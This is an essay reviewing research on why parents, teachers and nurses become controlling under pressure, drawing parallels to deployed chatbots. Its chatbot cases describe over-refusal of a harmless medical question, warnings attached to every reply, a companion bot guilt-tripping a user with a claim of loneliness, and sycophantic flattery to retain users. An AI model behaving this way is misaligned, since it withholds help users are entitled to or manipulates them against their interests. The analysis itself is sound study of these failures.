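# Situational pressures that make caregivers overbearing, and their counterparts in deployed AI systems

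## What it means for care to be overbearing

Care is overbearing when it pressures or overrides people more than their safety or ability requires. A parent finishes a child's homework, a nurse keeps a fit patient in bed, or a doctor hides a diagnosis. These caregivers may mean well, but they take over something the other person could have done or decided. Psychologists began to measure this side of parenting in the 1960s and have since extended the work to teachers and other caregivers, meaning anyone with day-to-day responsibility for another person's welfare or progress. Much of this research examines circumstances more than character, such as how ordinary caregivers behave when superiors judge them on results, or when they fear blame, see danger ahead or run short of time.

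Companies now offer AI chatbots as tutors, companions and sources of medical advice. These companies face their own pressures, including the wish to keep users coming back, the threat of lawsuits and competition from rivals. Such pressures could lead a company to build a chatbot that controls its users, makes them dependent by pleasing them, or withholds help. Fixing one of these faults can make another worse. Telling them apart requires definitions, which psychologists and philosophers have worked out for people.

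### Control, autonomy support and structure

Most of the psychological research draws on self-determination theory, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's account of motivation. Its proponents hold that everyone needs autonomy (the sense that one's actions are one's own), competence (the sense of being effective) and relatedness (the sense of being close to others). A controlling style frustrates autonomy most directly. Reeve (2009), in *Why Teachers Adopt a Controlling Motivating Style Toward Students*, describes it as pressure on students to think, feel or behave in a specific way. The controlling teacher considers only the teacher's own view, intrudes on what the student is doing, and pushes until the student complies. A teacher can give advice, such as a better way to hold a pencil, without being controlling. The teacher becomes controlling by pulling the pencil out of the student's hand and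 ordering her to hold it differently, without asking why she holds it that way. The pressure can come from outside, through commands, deadlines, rewards and threats, or from inside the student, through guilt, shame and the fear of losing someone's approval.

Autonomy support means helping from the other person's point of view by offering choices, giving reasons and letting them try things themselves. Brenning, Robichaud and colleagues (2020) count a parent as controlling if they take over a puzzle that a three-year-old is struggling with, and as autonomy-supportive if they ask whether the child could use any help and then follow the child's pace.

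Reeve and Jang (2006), in *What Teachers Say and Do to Support Students' Autonomy*, turned these ideas into behaviors an observer can time or count. They randomly assigned the trainee teachers in 72 pairs to be teacher or learner, then filmed each pair working on three-dimensional puzzles for ten minutes. Raters timed how long the teacher held the puzzle and counted how often the teacher showed a solution before the learner had a chance to find it. Reeve and Jang treated both behaviors as controlling. The autonomy-supportive behaviors included giving the learner time to work in his or her own way. They also included hints to a learner who seemed stuck, such as "It might be easier to work on the base first", because the learner still had to solve the puzzle.

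Afterwards the learners rated how free they had felt. Those who received more hints tended to feel more autonomous (a correlation of 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match), and those whose teachers held the puzzle more tended to feel less so (−0.32). Commands phrased as questions, such as "Can you move it like I showed you?", had the strongest negative correlation, at −0.48. Of the other behaviours expected to reduce autonomy, the time the teacher spent talking was almost unrelated to it and criticism was only weakly related, though the teachers in this study seldom criticised anyone. Reeve and Jang concede that the correlations don't establish cause and effect. A learner who looks lost may well prompt a teacher to give solutions.

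Structure is different from control, though people often confuse them because both involve rules. *Engaging Students in Learning Activities* (Jang, Reeve and Deci, 2010) defines structure as the amount and clarity of the information teachers give about what they expect and how to achieve it. Teachers provide structure through explicit directions, ongoing guidance that follows a plan, and feedback that shows students how to do better. To distinguish structure from control, the paper cites a 1984 experiment in which Richard Koestner and others gave children rules for a painting activity. Children who received the rules without reasons, and without any acknowledgement of how they might feel about them, engaged less with the painting than children who had no rules. Children who received the same rules with reasons and some sympathy engaged as much as those without rules.

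Whether a limit is controlling depends on how it is set and enforced. Soenens and Vansteenkiste (2010), in *A theoretical upgrade of the concept of parental psychological control*, imagine parents who want an adolescent home by midnight. Some explain why the rule matters and listen to objections. Others threaten the child, or give them the silent treatment for coming home late. Only the second group is controlling. Similarly, when Jang and colleagues had observers rate 133 high-school teachers, those who gave more structure also tended to give more autonomy support. But Jang and colleagues regard constantly repeating instructions that students already understand as control and intrusion, however helpful the instructions were the first time.

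A lack of rules does not in itself support autonomy. Aelterman, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2018), in *Toward an Integrative and Fine-Grained Insight in Motivating and Demotivating Teaching Styles*, asked 1,332 secondary-school teachers and 1,735 students to rate responses to twelve classroom situations. The ratings formed a circle with two axes: how far the teacher supports students' needs and how directive the teacher is. Alongside autonomy support, structure and control, they found a fourth style, chaos, which includes two approaches that neither pressure students nor help them. An "awaiting" teacher lets things take their course, and an "abandoning" teacher gives up on students and tells them to take responsibility for themselves.

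The finding is relevant to a disagreement within the theory. In 2009 Reeve treated control and autonomy support as two ends of one scale, so that less of one meant more of the other. Aelterman and colleagues, including Reeve, now treat them as separate dimensions, because a teacher can fail to support autonomy without pressuring anyone. The later view is better for judging chatbots because many of their failures consist of giving too little support.

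*Let Us Not Throw Out the Baby With the Bathwater* (Soenens, Vansteenkiste and Van Petegem, 2015) draws on studies across cultures to show that people can experience the same behavior from a caregiver differently. Children in Ghana, for instance, took "allowing me to do things my own way" as a sign of neglect. Children may also differ in how controlling they find a remark meant to make them feel guilty, but few will find it supportive. Soenens and Vansteenkiste also distinguish acting willingly from acting alone. A child may choose to rely on a parent's advice, and a parent may use guilt to force a child to cope without help, so a child's dependence or independence doesn't show whether the parent is controlling.

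### Paternalism and manipulation

Psychologists define control by what a caregiver does. Paternalism also depends on why. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes that X acts paternalistically towards Y, by doing or omitting something, when

- the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
- X does so without Y's consent; and
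- X does so only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's good.

Force, threats, lies, and withholding information that a person has a right to have all meet the first condition. Calling an act *paternalism* in this sense leaves open whether it was wrong. Dworkin reports John Stuart Mill's view that anyone who interferes with a sane adult for that adult's own good must justify it, whereas with a child the burden falls on whoever objects. Soft paternalists accept interference only for as long as it takes to find out whether the person is acting knowingly and voluntarily. They would stop a man from stepping onto a damaged bridge, tell him about the damage, and then let him cross if he still wanted to. Hard paternalists would sometimes stop him even if he knew about the damage. Some philosophers define the concept more broadly. *Internal and External Paternalism*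 includes interference with a person's decision-making, even when the person remains free to act.

Manipulation has no agreed definition. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, counterexamples have seriously undermined attempts to explain it as hidden influence, subversion of autonomy or bypassing of reason. For example, a candidate who uses biblical phrases in speeches so that religious voters will think he is one of them does not bypass their reasoning, since the trick works only if they draw that inference. The most influential account, which goes back to Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), treats manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator considers a mistake. This account suits people better than chatbots because it depends on the manipulator's beliefs, and nobody knows whether a language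 model has beliefs of that kind. A definition that works for both is influence that bypasses or exploits weaknesses in a person's reasoning, regardless of who benefits.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics a man might use to get a friend to do what he wants. He could make her feel guilty, threaten to sulk or withdraw his friendship, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. Guilt and the threatened loss of affection are also central to what psychologists call psychological control, so a caregiver who controls through guilt usually manipulates as well. But control, manipulation and paternalism don't always occur together. A teacher who shouts an order controls the class openly, without manipulating anyone, and isn't being paternalistic if the teacher's real concern is keeping the job. A physician who tells a widow that her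 husband died instantly, when in fact he suffered, misleads her for her own good without pressuring her.

### Where a chatbot's behaviour comes from

A chatbot's replies are shaped by several sources, so there is no single author whose motives one could examine. A developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In preference training, people then compare or rate the model's answers, often a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce more of what scores highly. Developers also write rules, for example on how to handle medical questions, and train the model to follow them. Filters, usually separate programs, check what the user types or what the model produces and can block it. Finally, the company that deploys the chatbot, which may not be the developer, adds standing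 instructions that the user normally never sees. These cover such things as persona, tone and subjects to avoid. An evasive or clinging reply may come from any of these sources, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

### Four cases

A parent who grabs a toddler about to step off the kerb limits the child's liberty, without consent and for the child's good, so the grab meets all three of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism. Hardly anyone would object, and even a soft paternalist need not, because a toddler does not understand what a car can do. The same grab would be overbearing with a sensible ten-year-old. In the psychologists' terms, grabbing the toddler is an intrusion, but what the parent does next matters more. The parent can provide structure by giving a reason and offering a hand to hold, or add control by shaming the child.

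Suppose a nurse will not let a patient walk to the bathroom alone, although the patient is steady and wants to go. Forbidding the walk without offering an alternative is controlling, whatever the reason. If the nurse is worried about the patient's hip, it is also paternalism, and the nurse owes a justification because the patient is a competent adult. If the nurse is chiefly worried about having to explain a fall, the third condition is not met. The refusal is then defensive practice, in which a caregiver chooses the action that best avoids blame over the one that best serves the patient. Motives can be mixed, and Dworkin himself wonders whether "only" is too strict. The patient doesn't get to walk in either case, which also happens when a bed alarm is used in place of the nurse's watching. A nurse who wanted to give structure could walk alongside once, point out the call button and then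 let the patient go alone.

The third case is a chatbot that answers a harmless medical question, such as how long a bruise usually takes to fade, only with advice to see a doctor. This may be paternalistic, but Dworkin's first condition covers only information that a person has a right to have. Patients have such a claim on their doctors, though it is much less clear whether users have one on a software company. The wider definition in *Internal and External Paternalism* would cover the case more easily, provided that the company wrote its rule for the users' good. If it wrote the rule to avoid lawsuits, the nearer comparison is with the nurse who fears blame. Under either motive, the reply is not controlling, because the user can easily ignore the suggestion and find the answer with a search. It is an example of over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request or watering down the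 answer, and it resembles the abandoning teacher far more than the domineering one. A chatbot that answered the question but then attached the same warning to every later reply would come closer to control as Jang and colleagues understand it.

Last, a companion chatbot answers a user's goodbye with a plea to stay, as some do, and adds that it will be lonely. The reply is controlling because it uses guilt to pressure the user, and it is also manipulative because the guilt rests on a doubtful claim that a machine will be lonely. It is hardly paternalistic unless the company sincerely believes that longer conversations are good for its users. If the company earns money from those conversations, profit is a simpler explanation.

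A company could also keep users for longer without any plea, through sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy or the user's interests. Sycophancy involves no pressure, and the user comes back gladly. This is the hardest of the possible outcomes to judge, because people may depend on others willingly. It becomes a problem when flattery has misled users about the worth of what they are getting, and they would reconsider if they knew.

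### Pressures from above, below and within

The nurse in the example might be a domineering person, or an easy-going one on a ward where a patient has just had a bad fall. A situational pressure, unlike a trait, comes with the setting, and the same person would act differently without it. Wuyts, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of social pressure and child failure on parents' use of control*, point out that earlier research dealt mostly with traits and asked how parents typically behave, although the same parents vary from day to day and from one situation to another. Random assignment separates the effects of situational pressures from those of traits. If an experimenter tells a randomly chosen half of a group of parents that a puzzle measures their child's intelligence, and tells the rest that it is a chance to learn and have fun, any systematic difference between the groups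 comes from the instructions, since domineering parents are equally likely to be in either group. Experimenters have used the same method with teachers, making some of them answerable for a student's results.

These researchers define pressure as a feeling of obligation to meet certain standards, whoever sets them. Wuyts and colleagues, following the psychologist Wendy Grolnick, argue that pressure narrows caregivers' attention to the outcome, so that control looks like the quickest way to achieve it. Letting a child work at their own pace takes time and patience that the caregiver no longer has. Often the caregiver feels the strain and starts giving orders without deciding to.

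*Pressure from above and pressure from below as determinants of teachers' motivation* (Pelletier, Seguin-Levesque and Legault, 2002) introduced the usual way to sort the sources of pressure. The study surveyed 254 teachers of Grades 1 to 12. Pressure from above meant the demands of the curriculum, colleagues and performance standards, and pressure from below meant teachers' impression that their students lacked motivation of their own. Teachers who reported more of either kind felt less self-determined in their work, and teachers who feel less self-determined tend to be more controlling. The survey recorded pressure as teachers perceived it, so controlling teachers may simply notice more of it.

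Reeve added pressure from within, which comes from a caregiver's own personality and beliefs, such as the belief that large rewards motivate a child best. Reeve lists the mistaken belief that control is the same as structure under pressure from above, though it could as easily count as pressure from within. Soenens and Vansteenkiste apply the scheme to parents, counting conflict between the parents as pressure from above, a child's difficult behaviour as pressure from below, and perfectionism or a fear of separation as pressure from within. Some researchers suspect that the pressures from within are the strongest, but as of 2010 few studies had measured all of them together.

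The line between situation and trait is less clear when the pressure comes from within. Perfectionism is a lasting disposition, but a stranger can put a parent's self-worth at stake just by saying that the child's puzzle is a test of intelligence.

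## Being held responsible for someone else's performance

A few sentences of instruction can make people teach in a more controlling way. Deci, Spiegel, Ryan and two co-workers showed this in *Effects of performance standards on teaching behavior of controlling teachers* (1982), in which they asked people to teach a student how to solve puzzles. They told some teachers, chosen at random, that the teacher had to ensure the student learned, that teachers are responsible for bringing students up to standard, and that a student should do well if tested on the puzzles. They told the rest that there were no performance standards. The instruction about standards carried no reward or penalty, and it mentioned a test only as a possibility.

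The teachers who had a standard to meet talked more, criticised their students more, gave more commands and allowed less choice. The extra commands and reduced choice are better evidence of control than the extra talk, because how much teachers talked in Reeve and Jang's similar puzzle task was almost unrelated to how free learners felt.

### An experiment in schools

The teachers in the 1982 experiment were students, so the experiment left open whether professional teachers would react the same way with children they knew. Flink, Boggiano and Barrett (1990), in *Controlling Teaching Strategies*, therefore recruited 15 fourth-grade teachers and 267 of their pupils from seven schools in one Colorado district. Each teacher taught groups of about five children for ten minutes at a time. The children practised solving anagrams and arranging pictures to tell a story.

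Flink and colleagues told seven randomly chosen teachers that their job was simply to help the children learn how to solve the problems. They told the other eight to ensure that the children performed well, and added almost the same words about responsibility and standards that Deci and colleagues had used. Right after the lesson, an experimenter who did not know which instruction the teacher had received tested the children on new anagrams, new picture sequences and a spatial task the lesson had not covered.

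The researchers also filmed the lessons. Three pairs of coders, who did not know the instructions either, counted what the teachers did and rated how they came across. A disconnected microphone spoiled the recordings of two teachers, leaving 13. The main results were as follows.

| Measure | Told to help pupils learn | Told to ensure pupils perform | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score, anagrams | 2.42 | 1.82 | yes |
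| Test score, spatial task (not taught) | 4.74 | 4.39 | borderline |
| Test score, picture sequences | 6.16 | 5.70 | no |
| Hints per half-minute | 0.33 | 0.52 | yes |
| Minutes of independent work, out of 5 | 2.38 | 1.31 | no |
| Choice allowed, rated 1 to 7 | 4.80 | 4.50 | no |
| How controlling, rated 1 to 7 | 2.69 | 3.07 | yes |
| Teacher's interest, rated 1 to 7 | 4.47 | 5.61 | yes |
| Teacher's competence, rated 1 to 7 | 6.21 | 6.39 | borderline |
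| Children's liking for the teacher, rated 1 to 7 | 4.60 | 5.65 | yes |

The pressured teachers came across as more controlling and more tense, though both groups scored in the lower half of the scale for control, less than half a point apart. The pressured teachers also gave more hints, but this may not be controlling, since Reeve and Jang's learners tended to feel freer when they received more hints. Teachers who only had to help made remarks about themselves, such as "I got that one wrong too", about five times as often as those who had to produce results.

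Flink and colleagues averaged the children's scores for each teacher before comparing the groups, so the experiment has 15 cases rather than 267. This was right because children who share a teacher are not independent tests of an instruction. But with only seven or eight teachers in a group, one gifted teacher or unusually quick class can shift the average. The researchers adjusted for each teacher's usual style and, in a separate analysis, for the children's motivation, but not for the children's existing skill at such problems.

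Even so, chance alone would produce an overall difference in test scores this large in fewer than one experiment in twenty. So the experiment is good evidence that the instruction lowered the children's scores, but weak evidence of how much. It is even weaker evidence of which of the teachers' behaviours was responsible, because no single one was reliably related to the scores.

The researchers had predicted that pressure and controlling teaching would together lower pupils' scores, and their data lean that way. Scores fell only where a teacher was both under pressure and controlling. Among teachers who weren't under pressure, the pupils of the more controlling ones did slightly better, if anything. Flink and colleagues suggest that children take directions as guidance when the teacher wants them to learn, and as pressure when the teacher wants a score. This is plausible and fits the distinction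 between structure and control. However, their analysis estimates eight quantities from 13 teachers, and its main version narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It passed only when the researchers added teachers' and children's tension to the measure of control.

### Better in the lesson, worse alone

Flink and colleagues describe an odd result from the 1982 experiment. Students of the controlling teachers solved more puzzles during the session, but students of the other teachers solved more without help.

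The simplest explanation is that the first count includes the teacher's work. If a teacher places five pieces of a puzzle and the student adds the sixth, the puzzle is solved, but the student has practised only the last step. Flink and colleagues tested their pupils after the lesson, away from the teacher, because a score obtained with the teacher present would reflect both the pupil's ability and the teacher's help. The gain during the lesson isn't guaranteed either. In a 1975 study by James Garbarino, older children tutored younger ones. Tutors who expected a reward were more critical and demanding than volunteers, and their pupils made more mistakes even while the tutors were helping them.

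A second explanation, from self-determination theory, is that children who feel someone else is running an activity lose the sense that it is theirs and put less into it afterwards, even when the task is new. Flink and colleagues included the spatial task to test this, because nobody had practised it and so lack of practice could not explain a poor score. The children of pressured teachers did score lower on it, but chance might just explain the difference. They liked the tasks as much as the other children did, and about as many said they would stay after school to do more. The researchers reply that children's stated attitudes are a poor guide to their motivation, and that too few classes answered the question about liking to reveal a small difference. Lack of practice looks like the safer explanation, but it has a gap too, because the two conditions hardly differed when a coder timed how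 long one child in each group spent looking at the work.

Someone who watches the lesson sees the children solve the puzzles but doesn't see the later test. The coders, who saw only the lessons, rated the pressured teachers as more interested and enthusiastic, and the children in those lessons seemed to like their teachers more. Flink and colleagues point out that head teachers and parents may therefore reward a teaching style that leaves children less able to work alone. Deci and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the ratings of female teachers but not male ones.

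### Mothers helping their children

Parents react to this kind of pressure too, though some react much more than others. In *Antecedents and consequences of mothers' autonomy support* (Grolnick, Gurland and colleagues, 2002), 60 mothers helped their third-grade children with two homework-like tasks, one with a map and one with a poem. Some of the mothers received instructions designed to make them feel that their own standing was at stake. These mothers were more controlling on the poem task. On the map task, the effect depended on the mother's existing style, and the most controlling were pressured mothers who already tended to be controlling.

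Later the children worked on similar tasks by themselves, and those whose mothers had been more controlling wrote less creative poems. This is weaker evidence than the rest of the study because the experimenters could not randomly assign how controlling each mother was, only whether she was put under pressure. Grolnick and colleagues also concluded that a child's competence affects how much autonomy a mother allows. If a child finds poems hard, the mother may be more controlling, and the child may write a less creative poem regardless.

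Grolnick, Price and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluative pressure in mothers*, studied social life rather than schoolwork. Another 60 mothers helped their fourth-grade children prepare to meet some new children, and the researchers told some mothers that the new children would evaluate their child. These mothers spent more time giving their children answers. The most controlling mothers were those who expected an evaluation and whose self-worth depended heavily on social success. Mothers who believed in controlling parenting were more controlling whether or not they expected an evaluation.

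The 2007 experiment shows that knowing others will judge her child is enough to put pressure on a mother, even if nobody holds her formally responsible. Both experiments also suggest that pressure strengthens a mother's existing tendencies, so an average across all mothers may overstate the effect on easy-going mothers and understate it for the rest. But dividing 60 mothers by both instruction and personality leaves perhaps 15 in each group, and patterns found in groups that small often fail to replicate.

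### What surveys of teachers add

These experiments lasted minutes, whereas teachers answer for their pupils' results for years. Researchers have mostly used questionnaires to study lasting pressure. *Pressure from above and pressure from below as determinants of teachers' motivation*, which surveyed 254 teachers, suggested that pressure makes teachers less self-determined, which in turn makes them more controlling.

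Pelletier and Sharp (2009), in *Administrative pressures and teachers' interpersonal behaviour in the classroom*, reviewed studies linking pressure on teachers to how they treat students. In one study, teachers who felt pressed by time, by the school authorities and by evaluation on their students' results also felt less competent, less autonomous and less connected to others. Those teachers were less self-determined in turn, and they gave students fewer reasons and less help. In another, teachers told interviewers that they became more controlling when they felt pressure to conform to certain teaching methods, and that they supported students' autonomy less when lesson time was short.

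Shortage of time was not linked to teaching style in every study. *Antecedents of primary school teachers' need-supportive and need-thwarting styles in physical education* (Escriva-Boulley, Haerens and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 509 French primary teachers about five pressures and measured two teaching styles. A need-supportive teacher offers autonomy support, structure and warmth, and a need-thwarting teacher is controlling and cold. Shortage of time was unrelated to either style (correlations of 0.05 and 0.01), although many of the teachers felt it. The researchers suggest that French primary schools give teachers some flexibility, since they don't have to give grades and have a cycle of several years to bring children to a given level. Their questions also asked whether physical education gets enough hours, which is different from feeling rushed during a lesson.

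In the researchers' statistical model, pressure to display authority was the strongest predictor of a need-thwarting style, with a standardised coefficient of 0.73, against 0.28 for the belief that rewards motivate children. The plain correlations are in the opposite order, at 0.26 for authority and 0.37 for rewards. Part of the gap between 0.73 and 0.26 arises because such models scale relationships up to allow for poor measurement, and the need-thwarting questions had a reliability of 0.49, where researchers usually want at least 0.70. One statement meant to capture the pressure was "As a teacher, I am expected to manage my class", which is close to a description of the job. The survey also did not measure responsibility for pupils' results, so it bears only indirectly on the experiments.

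Escriva-Boulley and colleagues' results also complicate the chain that Pelletier and Sharp describe. Teachers with disengaged pupils enjoyed and valued their teaching less and were less supportive. But teachers' motivation did not explain why those under pressure did more to thwart pupils' needs. Losing motivation may make a teacher less supportive without making them more controlling, which is a further reason to treat control and lack of support as separate failures.

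Vermote, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2022), in *Teachers' Psychological Needs Link Social Pressure with Personal Adjustment*, asked 482 Belgian secondary teachers about pressure from principals, colleagues and students. Pressure from students was most strongly related to how the teachers felt and taught. Teachers who felt coerced, inadequate or excluded at work reported more control and chaos in their classrooms, while those who felt free, capable and connected reported more autonomy support and structure. If students are the strongest source of pressure, a head teacher may change more by helping with an unruly class than by dropping a target.

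However, the surveys cannot establish this, because each collected its data at a single time and only from the teachers. A teacher who is having a bad year may give gloomy answers about both the pressure and the teaching. Some controlling teachers don't know that they are controlling, or don't want to say so. The French teachers rated their own need-thwarting behaviour at an average of 1.42 out of 5, and none scored above 3, whereas trained observers, according to Reeve, generally find that teachers lean towards control.

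The surveys also don't show which came first, since students may become unruly because the teacher is controlling. Pelletier and Sharp describe a 1968 experiment in which Aaron Lowin and James Craig found that supervisors became more controlling when subordinates seemed unproductive. Lowin and Craig called it an "object-lesson in the ambiguity of correlational data". Anyone who only compared offices would have concluded that strict supervision made subordinates less productive.

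*What factors influence the use of a controlling motivational style* (Nattrass, 2015) reviewed 26 papers on controlling teachers and concluded that pressures from above, below and within were all relevant. The research on pressure from within was inconsistent, and other researchers had replicated little of it except a link between control and teachers' lack of confidence in their own ability. Nattrass's own study, in which teaching assistants and pupils with learning difficulties drew together on an Etch A Sketch, did not find this link. However, the assistants were more controlling with pupils who had little confidence in their schoolwork.

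### Reeve's seven reasons

Accountability is one of seven reasons that Reeve gives for controlling teaching. They differ a good deal in the evidence behind them.

| Reason | Source of pressure | Evidence Reeve cites |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers have more power than students | above | People randomly placed in a powerful role tend to take charge and talk first |
| Teachers answer for students' behaviour and results | above | The experiments by Deci and by Flink and their colleagues |
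| American culture values control | above | Observers rate controlling teachers as more competent |
| Teachers confuse control with structure | above | Teachers who provide more structure are in fact less controlling |
| Students are passive or disruptive | below | Teachers became more controlling when students secretly working for the experimenter stopped paying attention |
| Teachers believe that larger rewards motivate better | within | Adults expected rewards to work better than explanations, even for making a child enjoy reading |
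| Some teachers have controlling personalities | within | Personality questionnaires predict how controlling observers find a teacher |

Experiments support the reasons that concern power, accountability and passive students. The evidence on structure shows that the belief is mistaken, but not that teachers hold it or act on it. The claim about American culture relies on the ratings in Flink and colleagues' experiment, where the gap in competence was less than a fifth of a point. The coders also found the pressured teachers livelier, so the higher ratings may reflect energy rather than control.

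Several of the reasons could easily act together. If a teacher believes in rewards, has a restless class and works for a principal who admires firmness, a demand for results adds to the reasons they already have to be controlling. Reeve describes teachers in this position as "social conduits" who pass the pressure on to their students.

### From responsibility to control

Wendy Grolnick's idea that pressure narrows a caregiver's attention is one way to connect the findings. Combined with the results from the classroom experiments, it would give the following sequence.

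1. Someone makes a caregiver answerable for how another person performs.
2. The caregiver's attention narrows to the result, so the learner's pauses and mistakes begin to look like lost time.
3. The caregiver gives answers and commands instead.
4. The result arrives, and onlookers approve.
5. The learner can do less alone and cares less about the task, so the caregiver sees even more need to push next time.

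The link from responsibility to controlling behaviour is the best tested. When experimenters assigned the pressure at random, they observed more control in student teachers, professional teachers and, with the exceptions already described, mothers. Studies by Deci and Flink and their colleagues offer some evidence that control brings success during the lesson and approval from onlookers. Experiments also support parts of the return path, showing that teachers and supervisors become more controlling with people who seem inattentive or unproductive. Pelletier and Sharp include this loop in their model and add that a class's poor results may also convince the school administration that it must act, which puts more pressure on teachers.

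The narrowing of attention is still an inference. Flink and colleagues recorded what teachers did and how tense they looked, and the questionnaires asked about feelings and motives, so neither measured what teachers were attending to. At least two other explanations fit the same behaviour. One, from the surveys, is that pressure frustrates teachers' own needs and wears them down until they no longer have the patience to let students work things out. This may well describe a hard school year, but it does not fit Flink's pressured teachers well, since they were tense yet more interested and enthusiastic than the others.

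The other, simpler explanation is that the teachers were just trying to deliver what the experimenters asked for, which was learning in one group and performance in the other. Anxiety about being responsible need not have played a part. Giving hints and cutting short the children's own attempts was a reasonable way to raise a score in ten minutes, even if it taught the children less. The instructions changed both the teachers' responsibility and their goal, so these experiments can't separate the effects of the two.

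One study that Pelletier and Sharp review suggests that the goal matters. Judith Harackiewicz and James Larson (1986) had people supervise others and told some of the supervisors to motivate their subordinates with money. These supervisors became more controlling, but the effect disappeared when supervisors did not have to rely on rewards to keep their subordinates interested. Pelletier and Sharp suggest that supervisors in this second situation became less controlling because they felt more responsible for whether their subordinates enjoyed the task. If they are right, being responsible for another person doesn't always lead to control, and a caregiver who has to answer for a learner's interest may behave quite differently from one who has to answer for a score. But the rewards changed along with the sense of responsibility, and the study involved supervisors and subordinates, not teachers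 and children.

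## Perceived danger, a failing child and the caregiver's own self-worth

Parents can feel pressure even when nobody has asked them for results. Their child may be struggling, the news may be alarming, or a bad school report may feel like a judgment of them as parents. Researchers have tested the first two pressures in experiments and have studied the third mainly through questionnaires. Their results are also relevant to whether parents are overbearing because of their personality or their circumstances.

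### A child who seems to be failing

In a 2017 experiment, Wuyts and colleagues tried to separate social pressure from the pressure of watching a child fail. They recruited 124 Belgian parents, 104 of them mothers, each with a child of about eleven. Each parent and child had ten minutes to work on puzzles together. Before the child came in, the experimenter told a random half of the parents that the puzzles reflected the child's intelligence and that they must make sure the child learned to solve them. The experimenter told the rest that the child could learn something and enjoy it.

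The experimenter also told some parents that a child of that age typically finishes three puzzles, and told others eight. Children in a pilot test had solved between three and six, so parents who heard three would see their child succeed and those who heard eight would see their child fall short. Combining the two instructions gave four groups of about 30 parents.

After the ten minutes, the experimenter returned, told the pair how they had done, pretended to switch off the camera and left to take an urgent phone call. For the next five minutes, the pair could try two new puzzles or read magazines and comics. Coders who did not know the instructions rated how controlling the parent was in both periods. Controlling behaviour included taking over the pieces, hurrying the child, criticising and giving unasked-for advice at every step.

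| Measure | Learning task, child succeeds | Learning task, child fails | Intelligence task, child succeeds | Intelligence task, child fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control during the task, 0 to 5 | 2.36 | 2.61 | 2.54 | 2.70 |
| Control in the free period, 0 to 5 | 1.43 | 1.53 | 1.95 | 2.13 |
| Parent's tension, 1 to 5 | 1.53 | 1.63 | 1.52 | 2.25 |
| Puzzles assembled | 3.93 | 4.26 | 3.83 | 4.88 |
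| Share of puzzles correct | 79% | 73% | 79% | 68% |

The child's failure made parents more controlling during the task, with a medium effect size by convention (partial eta-squared of 0.06). Failure accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in parents' scores, leaving aside variation due to the other instruction. Social pressure had an effect of 0.03 during the task, which narrowly missed statistical significance. In the free period, social pressure had an effect of 0.06 and failure had almost none.

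Wuyts and colleagues had not predicted this difference in timing. They suggest that a failing child demands attention at once, but only while there is a target to miss. The remark about intelligence may have needed time to take effect, or may have worked because the experimenter repeated it after the task. But the delay may not be real. Social pressure was already pushing scores up during the task, and with 124 parents the gap between 0.03 and 0.06 could easily be chance. The free-period scores also come only from the 99 pairs who picked up the new puzzles.

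The failure instruction made the child look slow, but it also implied a fast pace, since a parent who expects eight puzzles in ten minutes has little more than a minute for each. Coders counted hurrying the child as a form of control, so time pressure may explain some of the effect. Hurrying did little for the pairs, who assembled more puzzles but got a smaller share of them right.

Parents reported more tension only when they had heard the puzzles linked to intelligence and also saw their child fail. Those who had heard that the puzzles were for learning and fun became more controlling with a failing child without reporting noticeably more tension. Across all parents, tension was almost unrelated to control during the task (a correlation of 0.08), while worry about the child's failure was modestly related to it (0.25). This fits Grolnick's idea that attention narrows to the result better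 than it fits the idea that strained parents lose patience. However, parents answered the questions about tension and worry at the end, when they already knew how their child had done.

### Alarming news

There is an evolutionary reason to expect danger to make parents controlling. *Relations among Perceived Threat, Controlling Parenting, and Middle School Children's Control Beliefs* (Gurland and Grolnick, 2023) draws on Randolph Nesse's argument that defences against danger should err towards false alarms. Reacting to an imaginary threat usually does a parent much less harm than overlooking a real one, which may mean losing a child. The argument makes the link plausible but doesn't show that it exists.

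In 2005 the same two researchers filmed 40 mothers helping their third-grade children with homework-like tasks. The mothers also answered questions about how much they worried about the world their children would inherit, how scarce they thought opportunities were, and how unpredictable life seemed. Those who saw the world as more threatening were more controlling. The 2023 study used the same questions with 201 families, nearly all represented by mothers, and asked the children how controlling their parents were. The link between perceived threat and control was small (a standardised coefficient of 0.21), and the link with low family income was at least as strong.

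Worry about children's future was more closely related to control than beliefs about scarcity were. The researchers followed the families for a year but related threat to control only at the start, so the study can't show which came first. A survey of 909 Australian parents of older teenagers, *Overprotective Parenting* (2026), found that mothers who saw more threat in the world were more overprotective, but found no such link among fathers. This survey can't establish cause and effect either.

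Robichaud, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Environmental Threats on Controlling Parenting and Children’s Motivation*, tested the causal claim. They visited 101 Canadian mothers at home, each with a child aged 8 to 12. Each mother filled in a questionnaire about her views on raising children, including whether children should always obey, while her child copied patterns with coloured blocks in another room. She then listened to an eight-minute audio report, supposedly for university research on how well different ways of communicating work.

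Half the mothers, chosen at random, heard a report that today's children face bullying, early exposure to pornography, relentless competition at school and an education system that cannot protect them. The other half heard a report about growing interest in local food. Each mother then spent about ten minutes helping her child with block patterns the child had found hard. An observer who did not know which report the mother had heard watched a film of the session and counted her controlling and supportive acts. Afterwards the child rated statements such as "I felt that my mother helped me too much".

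The observer classed 42 per cent of the mothers' acts as controlling after the alarming report and 40 per cent after the other one, which is no real difference. But mothers who already favoured a controlling style were clearly more controlling after the alarming report. Since the overall average hardly changed, the less controlling mothers must have become slightly less so, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. The children did rate mothers who had heard the alarming report as more controlling on average (1.52 against 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 4), and the researchers found no reliable sign that this depended on the mother's style.

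### Why the observer and the children disagreed

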